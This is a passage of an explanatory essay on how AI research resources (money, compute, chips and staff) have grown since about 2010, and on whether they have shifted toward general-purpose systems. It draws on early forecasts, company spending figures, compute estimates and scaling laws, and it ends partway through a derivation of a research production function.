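# The Expected Growth of AI Research Resources and the Turn to General-Purpose Systems

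## The forecast and where the field stood around 2010

Artificial intelligence (AI) research develops new methods and models that let computers do tasks such as recognising speech, translating, planning and writing software. It uses people's time, computing power, data and money. Since about 2009, some researchers and forecasters have argued that these inputs would rise sharply over the following decade, and that a growing share would go to systems that handle many kinds of task instead of one.

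The forecast combines two claims, that resources for AI research would grow and that a larger share of them would go to general-purpose systems, and either can be true without the other. If a field's annual spending grows from $100 million to $1 billion over ten years while its spending on general systems grows from $5 million to $50 million, the first claim is true and the second is false, even though general systems receive ten times as much money. If the field's budget stays flat but it drops its chess programs and fraud detectors to work on something broader, the second claim is true and the first is false. Nobody around 2010 seems to have stated the forecast in quite this two-part form, but several people each held part of it. Most of them belonged to a small community that already took human-level AI seriously, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism.

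### Terms

AI research resources are the computing power, skilled labour, data and money used to develop new AI methods and models. They include the wages of an engineer developing a better spam filter, but not the electricity the finished filter uses to sort mail. Compute is short for computing power used for AI, and people measure it in operations, chips or electrical capacity. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data, such as using thousands of hours of recordings to produce a speech recogniser for a phone. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time the phone takes dictation.

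A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply that skill to another problem without extensive reprogramming. A general-purpose system handles many kinds of task, including some its makers did not plan for. The same chatbot can draft a letter, explain a tax form and find the mistake in a spreadsheet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, like a new employee who could move from accounts to the legal department and pick up the work. Definitions vary. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional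 feats such as developing new scientific theories.

A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that own the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An online shop probably rents its servers from one. A frontier developer builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute, or better performance for the same compute. A research production function is an equation that relates research inputs to the rate of progress.

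### Four sums that people confuse

A baker who buys an oven has made a capital expenditure. The wages she pays an assistant to try out new recipes are research spending. The flour, gas and hours for one large batch are the cost of that batch. If a cousin buys a fifth of the bakery for $20,000, that is investment in the company, and the baker may spend the money on the oven, the assistant or a new sign.

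Four measures of AI spending cover different things. Capital expenditure buys long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centers, only some of which are used for research. Research spending pays for people and experiments, including the many experiments that fail. The cost of a training run covers one computation and excludes most of the work that led up to it. Investment in AI companies is the money investors pay for a stake in them. These measures overlap, so adding them counts some dollars twice. For example, a startup may spend an investor's money on a training run that uses servers a hyperscaler has already counted as capital expenditure.

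Published figures usually cover one of the four. Our World in Data's *Private investment in artificial intelligence* (2025) covers venture capital and similar private deals. It leaves out publicly traded companies, corporate research, government funding and data centers, so it would not show a doubling of Google's AI research budget. For government research spending, *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports a count by economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI-related projects at 13 agencies in eight countries received $207 million in 2001 and nearly $3.6 billion in 2019. "AI-related" is a loose label, since the agencies include the US National Institutes of Health, where much of the work counted is presumably medicine that uses AI.

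### Money and people around 2010

The size of the field was difficult to measure. Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick (2014), in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared AI with the whole of computer science by journals, papers, conferences, prizes and grants, and found that AI made up about a tenth by most of these measures. Their only detailed source on funding was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research in the United States. In 2011, NSF had $636 million for computer science, of which $169 million went to a division with three programs, including an AI program called Robust Intelligence. If the three programs received equal shares, AI got $56 million. This is a rough guess, and it excludes spending by the US military's research agencies and by companies. NSF's *AI Impacts*, a recent factsheet, puts the agency's share at roughly 25%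 of federal support for AI research at US universities. If the share was similar in 2011, federal support for university AI research came to a few hundred million dollars a year, which is tiny compared with present-day budgets.

Trends at the time didn't point to a surge either. By Muehlhauser and Sinick's count, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years up to 2010. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, the budget of the NSF division that includes Robust Intelligence rose from $151 million in 2009 to $195 million in 2015, a little over 4% a year. A sharp rise in resources would have required money from elsewhere, and some came from investors. By the same account, equity deals with AI startups grew more than eightfold between the start of 2012 and the end of 2016, to $5 billion. But many of those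 startups applied existing techniques to advertising or health care, so the figure is a better measure of investors' interest in AI than of research.

General-purpose work was a small part of this small field. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel wrote in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011) that human-level AI had been a core goal since the field began but now took up only a fraction of its efforts. It was also faintly disreputable. Legg was then working with neuroscientists at University College London. In the comments under his yearly review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he remarked that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers for fear that colleagues would take them for cranks. This makes the baseline for the second claim hard to establish, because some of the AGI research that appeared later may be work that people had stopped hiding.

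In 2010 Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, estimated what it would cost to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character with roughly a small child's understanding, from a design he had been refining since 1996. He wanted about ten AI programmers, five people each for infrastructure, robotics, virtual worlds and support, two coordinators and a business manager. These 33 people would cost an average of $130,000 each a year, or $4.3 million in total. Hardware and an office brought the budget to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He thought that working in a cheaper country might reduce the total to $10 million. Salaries made up 86% of the yearly budget, so machines were a minor expense in this plan and the scarce resource was skilled people.

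Goertzel could not raise the money. OpenCog had possible funding to pay a handful of people for two years. He had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford the whole sum, and many were sympathetic, but a funder who checked with an AI professor at the local university was likely to hear that human-level AI was centuries away. Goertzel concluded that only a striking demonstration would change their minds, as the Sputnik satellite had changed minds about space flight, but he recognized that he needed the money to produce one. His failure to raise it is fairly good evidence of how willing funders were to pay for AGI research in 2010, but weak evidence about whether his design would have worked.

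Others did better with a smaller request. DeepMind (2019) dates the company's founding by Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to the same year, 2010. It raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google* puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. Even people who worried about a rush into AGI had imagined far smaller sums. The forum post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* supposed that the $15 million the startup Vicarious had just raised would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years, or $45 million a year. A third of the money would pay for some 1,500 person-years of basic research. The post presents this as close to a worst case. Google paid more than that ten-year total for DeepMind alone, although a purchase price is not research spending.

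### What the experts thought money would do

In March 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, an AGI research conference in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students; others led research at independent AI organisations or technology firms, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. Participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human), doing the work of a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human level. They gave a best guess and a range of dates at different levels of confidence, then answered again assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*).

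AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Asking participants to assume $100 billion in funding moved the dates by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some participants read $1 billion instead, but even that is about eighteen times the NSF estimate for 2011, so the error affects the result less than it might seem to.

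Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and that money could not speed these up. Several expected a flood of funding to slow progress, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration, and one thought it would help a field suppress dissent. Another held that AGI depended on generations of tools, each of which needs time to mature however large the budget. Participants also had in mind the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded effort under a single paradigm. Several recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches. Goertzel and colleagues point out that the participants stood to gain most from extra money, so their doubts were probably sincere.

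That seems right, but the survey bears on the forecast only indirectly. Participants said what effect more money would have, but did not have to say whether they expected it to come. The sample was small and, as AI Impacts notes, probably selected for optimism about dates. More important, nearly all participants seem to have assumed the money would go to salaries and grants. If progress depended heavily on compute, which money can buy directly, the argument about a few gifted theorists would be much weaker.

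The dates still match expert opinion surprisingly well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. But the survey's definition of AGI requires much more than conversation. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

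### Why some people expected growth anyway

Legg gave the clearest early account of how promising results would attract more resources. He presented it in a talk to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009, and *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his closing slide. Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10^15 operations a second) and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms of the kind then known as deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, in which many layers of simple units learn from data. He concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that some would get promising results and then gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would run at an exaflop (10^18 operations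 a second). He worried that there would be no practical theory of how to make such systems safe.

The important step in Legg's scenario is when a group with promising results on a desktop gets a supercomputer with a thousand times the compute. This doesn't require the field's total budget to grow, so the scenario is mainly about the second claim, the shift towards generality, which comes about as resources concentrate on a few successful groups. In his December post, Legg also expected the fastest machines to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, so that computing power would probably no longer limit progress towards AGI and the open question was the algorithms. He put the most likely year for AGI at 2025, the mean at 2028, and 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI forecasting, objected in the comments that people with similar knowledge disagreed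 widely, and that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI roughly agreed with him, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon treated the question more systematically in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They listed things that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI: more hardware, better algorithms, very large datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, and a growing world scientific workforce. They also included economic and first-mover incentives. As narrow programs approached human ability in more fields, employers would want to replace workers with cheaper and more reliable machines, and so would pay for the research. Once AI looked within reach, companies and governments would see a large advantage in having it first,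 and might invest heavily for fear that somebody else would get it before them.

They set four "speed bumps" against these. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, might end. The easy discoveries might run out, so that each new advance takes more effort than the last. A war or other disaster might halt science. And people might not want to build such machines, or might act to prevent it. AI budgets had collapsed before because funders lost patience, a more ordinary reason than any of these. Both lists are about when AI arrives, and only some of the items are about spending. Scarcer discoveries, for instance, could slow progress but raise spending if companies respond by hiring more researchers.

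By 2015 the economic incentive to invest in AI research was real. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which accompanied a research priorities document by Daniel Dewey, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, describes a "virtuous cycle" that begins when a technique such as speech recognition or image classification moves from the laboratory to commercial use. Then "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money", which draws more investment into research. For example, if a company sells $10 billion of advertising a year, a better prediction method that raises sales by half a percent would earn it an extra $50 million, close to the NSF's entire estimated budget for Robust Intelligence in 2011.

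This is a much better argument for growth than anything available in 2009, because it doesn't depend on anyone believing in AGI. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for expecting more general systems. A company that gains half a percent on advertising is being rewarded for a narrow system.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed both parts of the forecast in 2016. On resources, he observed that researchers were moving into machine learning quickly and that several heavily funded laboratories had started since 2010, including DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and OpenAI, whose backers had committed $1 billion. One prominent researcher had said publicly that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the 1950s. Karnofsky worried that experts who gave offhand dates for advanced AI were extrapolating from a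 period with little funding and not accounting for this growth. Muehlhauser and Sinick had similarly argued that funding, researcher-years adjusted for quality, and computing power are better guides to progress than calendar years.

Karnofsky was less sure about generality. Each intellectual skill might need its own algorithm, in which case research would advance through many specialised insights, or a few methods might work for most skills with little adaptation. He thought that most of AI's history fit the first possibility, but that deep learning had begun to supply evidence for the second. The same family of methods was now winning at image recognition, speech transcription and the board game Go, and in 2015 one system had learned to play many Atari video games at a human-like level without separate tuning for each. He expected the excitement and money to bring more attempts to find out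 how widely deep learning could be applied, but he still called the question open.

### The argument in premises

The first conclusion, that AI research resources will grow, could be true even if all the new money went to better advertising and fraud detection. The second, that the field will turn to general-purpose systems, therefore has its own premises.

1. AI methods have begun to yield products that people pay for, and at commercial scale a small improvement is worth a great deal.
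2. Companies that can profit from such improvements, or that fear a rival will do so first, spend more on AI research. Governments may follow out of the same fear.
3. The extra resources buy enough progress to keep new improvements coming. Most of the AGI-09 participants doubted this where AGI was concerned.
4. For ten years nothing breaks the cycle, whether hardware limits, exhausted ideas, disaster, deliberate restraint or impatient funders.
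5. Therefore resources for AI research rise sharply within ten years.
6. A few methods work across many kinds of task with little adaptation.
7. Developing one general-purpose system then costs less, or earns more, than developing a separate narrow system for each task.
8. The people who control research budgets recognise this and are willing to pay for general systems, as most of the funders Goertzel approached in 2010 were not.
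9. Therefore a growing share of the resources goes to general-purpose systems.

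## How much money, compute and labour the field receives

Capital expenditure is the largest sum people quote for AI, and the easiest to check, because listed companies have to report it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) gathered figures for five American companies, in billions of dollars, to use in a model of economic growth.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
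|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The total stayed flat through 2023, then rose by 51% and 69%, and it will nearly double in 2026 if the companies keep to their plans. They were probably already changing what they bought in the flat year. The chip designer Nvidia more than quadrupled its AI sales in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so some buyers presumably cut back on other equipment before they raised their budgets. (Epoch is a research organisation that estimates chip sales, training costs and similar quantities.)

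The five companies' spending rose from 0.6% of US GDP in 2022 to 1.2% in 2025. It is forecast to reach 2.4% in 2026, or nearly 14% of all US private fixed investment. By comparison, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter point out that these ratios are approximate because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with the US economy alone.

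The total includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and all the companies' offices. If this ordinary spending has stayed at the 2022 level of $155 billion, roughly $226 billion went to the AI build-out in 2025. That is probably a little low, since part of the 2022 money already went to AI. The companies also account for their spending differently. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, Microsoft includes certain leases, and Meta adds lease repayments. Microsoft gives no annual forecast, so its 2026 figure comes from analysts. Wachter and Wachter consider the accounting differences small compared with the growth. That is fair for the total, but these figures are not a sound basis for ranking Microsoft against Meta.

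The table also leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and four firms that rent out data centers (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda), which together spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Still, Epoch AI estimates that the five companies in the table held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the table covers most of the build-out.

Spending would have to rise steeply during 2026 to reach the forecast of $755 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports spending of $156 billion in the first quarter, up from $141 billion in the quarter before. If the two sources measure the same thing, the companies would have to average about $200 billion in each remaining quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a lower forecast in April, nearly $700 billion, and noted that some of the money pays for data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing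 systems instead of new computing power.

Capital expenditure captures very little of what a developer spends on compute if it rents its machines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. Its capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of the year (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), while its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the machines it used belong to companies such as Amazon and Google, which already count them in their own capital expenditure.

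### Chips and electricity

Counting chips avoids some of these accounting problems. Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia data center chip that led the surge of 2023. A newer chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by one quarter, and about 12 million if it lags by two. An earlier version of the count, from January 2026, came to more than 15 million. Those chips would need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

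The world's stock of AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

A count of chips does not show how they are used. Meta, for example, also uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram, and frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The count is also based on peak speed, which no chip sustains in practice.

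OpenAI's compute is better documented than any other developer's, because only OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centers over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into numbers of chips.

| End of year | Power capacity (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

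The power available to OpenAI tripled each year to 1.9 gigawatts, enough to supply about 1.5 million average American homes. Its compute grew faster, by roughly four times a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. A gigawatt ran about half a million H100-equivalents in 2023 and over 900,000 in 2025. Converting power to compute requires assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, so Epoch gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's total in 2025.

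This estimate fits OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its stock of chips grew steadily over the year, OpenAI had about a million H100-equivalents on average and paid a little under $2 per chip-hour, a believable rental price. The series leaves out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI thinks that including them might raise the total by about 25%, or by 50% at most.

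Other developers' compute is harder to measure. The same work estimates that Google DeepMind has between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search advertising.

### The research share

OpenAI's data centers serve about a billion users as well as its researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes both experiments and training. A larger share went to R&D in 2024.

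Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years. Amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion is presumably only part of what OpenAI paid for research compute. That would explain why Epoch's own estimate of R&D compute is about $5 billion, more than the $4 billion total for training and research. For 2025, Epoch gives a projected $9 billion for R&D compute. This is an 80% increase, although R&D's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from nearly three quarters to a little over half.

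Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a longer series by combining Epoch's data with the tax returns that OpenAI filed as a nonprofit. They found that OpenAI's R&D compute grew roughly exponentially from 2018 to 2025. To convert dollars into operations, they had to make some guesses about chips, prices and how heavily OpenAI used its machines. They also assumed that OpenAI spent nothing on inference in 2022. That can't be quite right, because it launched ChatGPT that year, but the error is probably small.

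Most R&D compute doesn't go into the models that companies release. Before the final training run, developers run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial training data and train models that they never publish. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the two for OpenAI and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of each final run with a simple equation:

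cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Suppose a run takes 10^24 operations on Nvidia's H800, which peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 25% utilisation, one chip does about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour, so the run needs 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. Their results have wide margins because, across those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

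Final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost $5 million or $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to about 12%. The shares of computing operations may differ from these shares of spending, because failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle more often during experiments.

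The three shares are surprisingly close, given that OpenAI spent over twenty times as much on R&D compute as either Chinese company. Followers can copy what works, so they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax may fit that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Anyone tracking the field through the cost of famous training runs would have missed about nine tenths of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

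### One company's year

Anthropic's 2025 finances show how much a company's total spending can differ from its research spending. Epoch AI worked from figures in The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, implying expenses of $9.7 billion. Anthropic also reported a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, all of which Epoch counts as inference. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch counts as all of its R&D compute.

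Anthropic's total compute spending was therefore $6.8 billion, of which 60% went to R&D. If its final training runs took the same share as at the other three developers, they cost between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion, and experiments and other preparatory work took the remaining $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion. Another $2.9 billion paid for staff and everything else. Epoch can't separate researchers' pay from that of salespeople and lawyers, so Anthropic's full research spending was between $4.1 billion, if none of the $2.9 billion went to research, and $7 billion, if all of it did.

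The compute total is fairly reliable. Anthropic's cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, which also comes to between $6 billion and $7 billion. The total for expenses is less certain. Details of the prospectus that emerged in September 2026 showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, as Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. The $5.2 billion loss excludes depreciation and other items, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. But the breakdown leaves out around $3 billion of costs, some of which may have gone to research.

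Anthropic's compute bill has since grown very quickly. It was $433 million in all of 2023. In 2026 it was about $3.3 billion in the first quarter, $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. We can't assume that 60% of this went to research, because revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, and serving the extra customers requires inference.

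OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $13 billion on R&D compute in 2025, about 3% of the five companies' $381 billion in capital expenditure. Google, Meta and xAI don't publish comparable figures. Even if each had spent as much on R&D compute as OpenAI, the five developers' total would be $40 billion, or roughly a tenth of that capital expenditure. The comparison is crude because it sets one year's rent against the purchase of equipment that lasts several years. Still, it suggests that using capital expenditure to measure the size of AI research would overstate it many times over.

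### Investors and governments

In late May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, thirteen times the $5 billion that AI Impacts gives for equity deals with AI startups at the end of 2016. But a company may hold much of the money it raises to spend later. By Tully's account, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for about three years of compute at the third-quarter rate. It has also signed $630 billion in infrastructure contracts and can't cancel 70% of that amount. These contracts commit it to spending in future years, so they don't count as present spending.

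Losses are also a poor guide to how much a company spends on research. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Government research budgets are small compared with AI companies' spending. OpenAI alone spent more on R&D compute in 2024 than the nearly $3.6 billion that the OECD counted at 13 government agencies in 2019. Public budgets have presumably grown since then, but those agencies would have had to raise their budgets nearly fourfold by 2025 to match OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on R&D compute.

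### Researchers and their share of the budget

Salaries made up 86% of the budget Ben Goertzel drew up in 2010 for an AGI toddler. Epoch AI's breakdown of three companies' expenses shows that developers now spend their money very differently.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
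| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | – | 27% | 15% |

Even if every employee of MiniMax and Z.ai were a researcher, compute would make up about three quarters of what each company spent on research and the people doing it. For Anthropic, the same assumption gives 59%, and the true figure must be higher because some of its staff costs went to other work. Salaries, which the AGI-09 participants mostly had in mind, are now the smaller part of this spending.

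Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track this capital share of R&D spending, along with their number of researchers and how they distribute compute, as signs of how far AI is taking over AI research. The capital share alone would be hard to interpret, because it rises if AI agents replace researchers but also if a company keeps all its researchers and gives them bigger experiments to run. Tracking the number of researchers helps to distinguish these two cases.

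According to Nolan, Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, about 160 times the 33 people in Goertzel's plan. The employee count is only an upper limit on the number of researchers at Anthropic, because it includes people who sell Claude to businesses or deal with regulators.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research labour, because software now does some of the work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own), valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. An experiment that a junior engineer would have coded in 2023 may now be coded by an agent and counted as compute. A company could therefore keep the same number of researchers for a year and still end up with much more research labour, though nobody has a good way to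 convert agents' work into an equivalent number of engineers.

### When more money buys less

The research capacity a budget buys depends on prices. For most of the boom, price changes allowed the field to buy more with the same money. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a developer that doubled its compute budget in a year could expect about 2.6 times as much compute. This is one reason the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025 even though the largest buyers raised their capital expenditure by only about 70%.

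In 2026, however, the rental price of a chip-hour rose about 30%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch thinks the most likely cause is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to secure capacity at once. Chip factories and data centers take time to build, so in the short run extra spending mostly affects who gets the existing machines. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. If the payment were for the first site alone, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, compared with the roughly $2 that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. Including the second site lowers the actual price by an unknown amount, but Epoch still suspects a large premium.

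Spending on labour can also rise without adding researchers, for example if a hundred of them move from one company to another for double the pay. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages to help the company catch up in frontier AI. Higher pay may draw in people from physics or finance after a few years, but few of them can replace somebody who has already trained a frontier model.

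Serving customers also takes part of the compute budget. Suppose a developer spends 60% of that budget on R&D, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2025. If it doubles the budget over a year while the price of a chip-hour rises by 30%, it gets 1.54 times as much compute. If it also has to cut the R&D share to 50% to meet customer demand, its researchers get only 28% more compute than they had at the start of the year.

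## How much progress extra resources buy

Forecasting AI progress requires an estimate of how much better systems get with more money, chips and people. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon compare this with forecasting when a crew will finish a ditch. It is better to estimate the feet dug per hour of work and the hours of work to come than to extrapolate from the feet dug per year, because the size of the crew can change. One man digging ten feet a day needs nine days to dig the last ninety feet, but only three if two others join him.

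Progress in research is harder to forecast than progress in digging a ditch. An hour of work may produce less each year as the easy discoveries run out. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so doubling the number of researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips.

### What a bigger training run buys

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, data and size of the model. The best-known ones describe pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute roughly as follows:

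loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, multiplying it by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a developer can train several small models, extend the line and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, still recommends loss for this purpose in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

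METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to what customers pay for than loss is. This measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task, in hours of a human professional's work, that an AI agent completes half the time. Whitfill and colleagues examined how the time horizon depends on compute within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales the relation was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and its slope implies that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. One common slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The evidence is still thin because they inferred most of the time horizons from other tests, and the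 line seemed to level off at the top.

A forecast based on pretraining alone would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

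Pretraining progress has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the logarithm of its measure fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The set of code is small, so the exact ratio may not hold up. But a sevenfold speedup is hard to explain by larger budgets alone, which suggests that methods also improved.

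### A production function for research

Whitfill and colleagues treat better methods as a multiplier on compute. If methods become twice as efficient, a training run of 10^25 operations gives the result that used to take 2 × 10^25. They call the multiplier A, and training compute times A is "effective compute". For the growth of A, they use an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth:

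growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when more experiments are run, and β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because β is positive, each improvement takes more research than the last. If β were zero, a constant research budget would improve methods by the same percentage every year.

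In steady growth, the left side of the equation stays constant, so the right side must too. That requires E^λ to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Raising a quantity to the power λ multiplies its growth rate by λ, which gives:

λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

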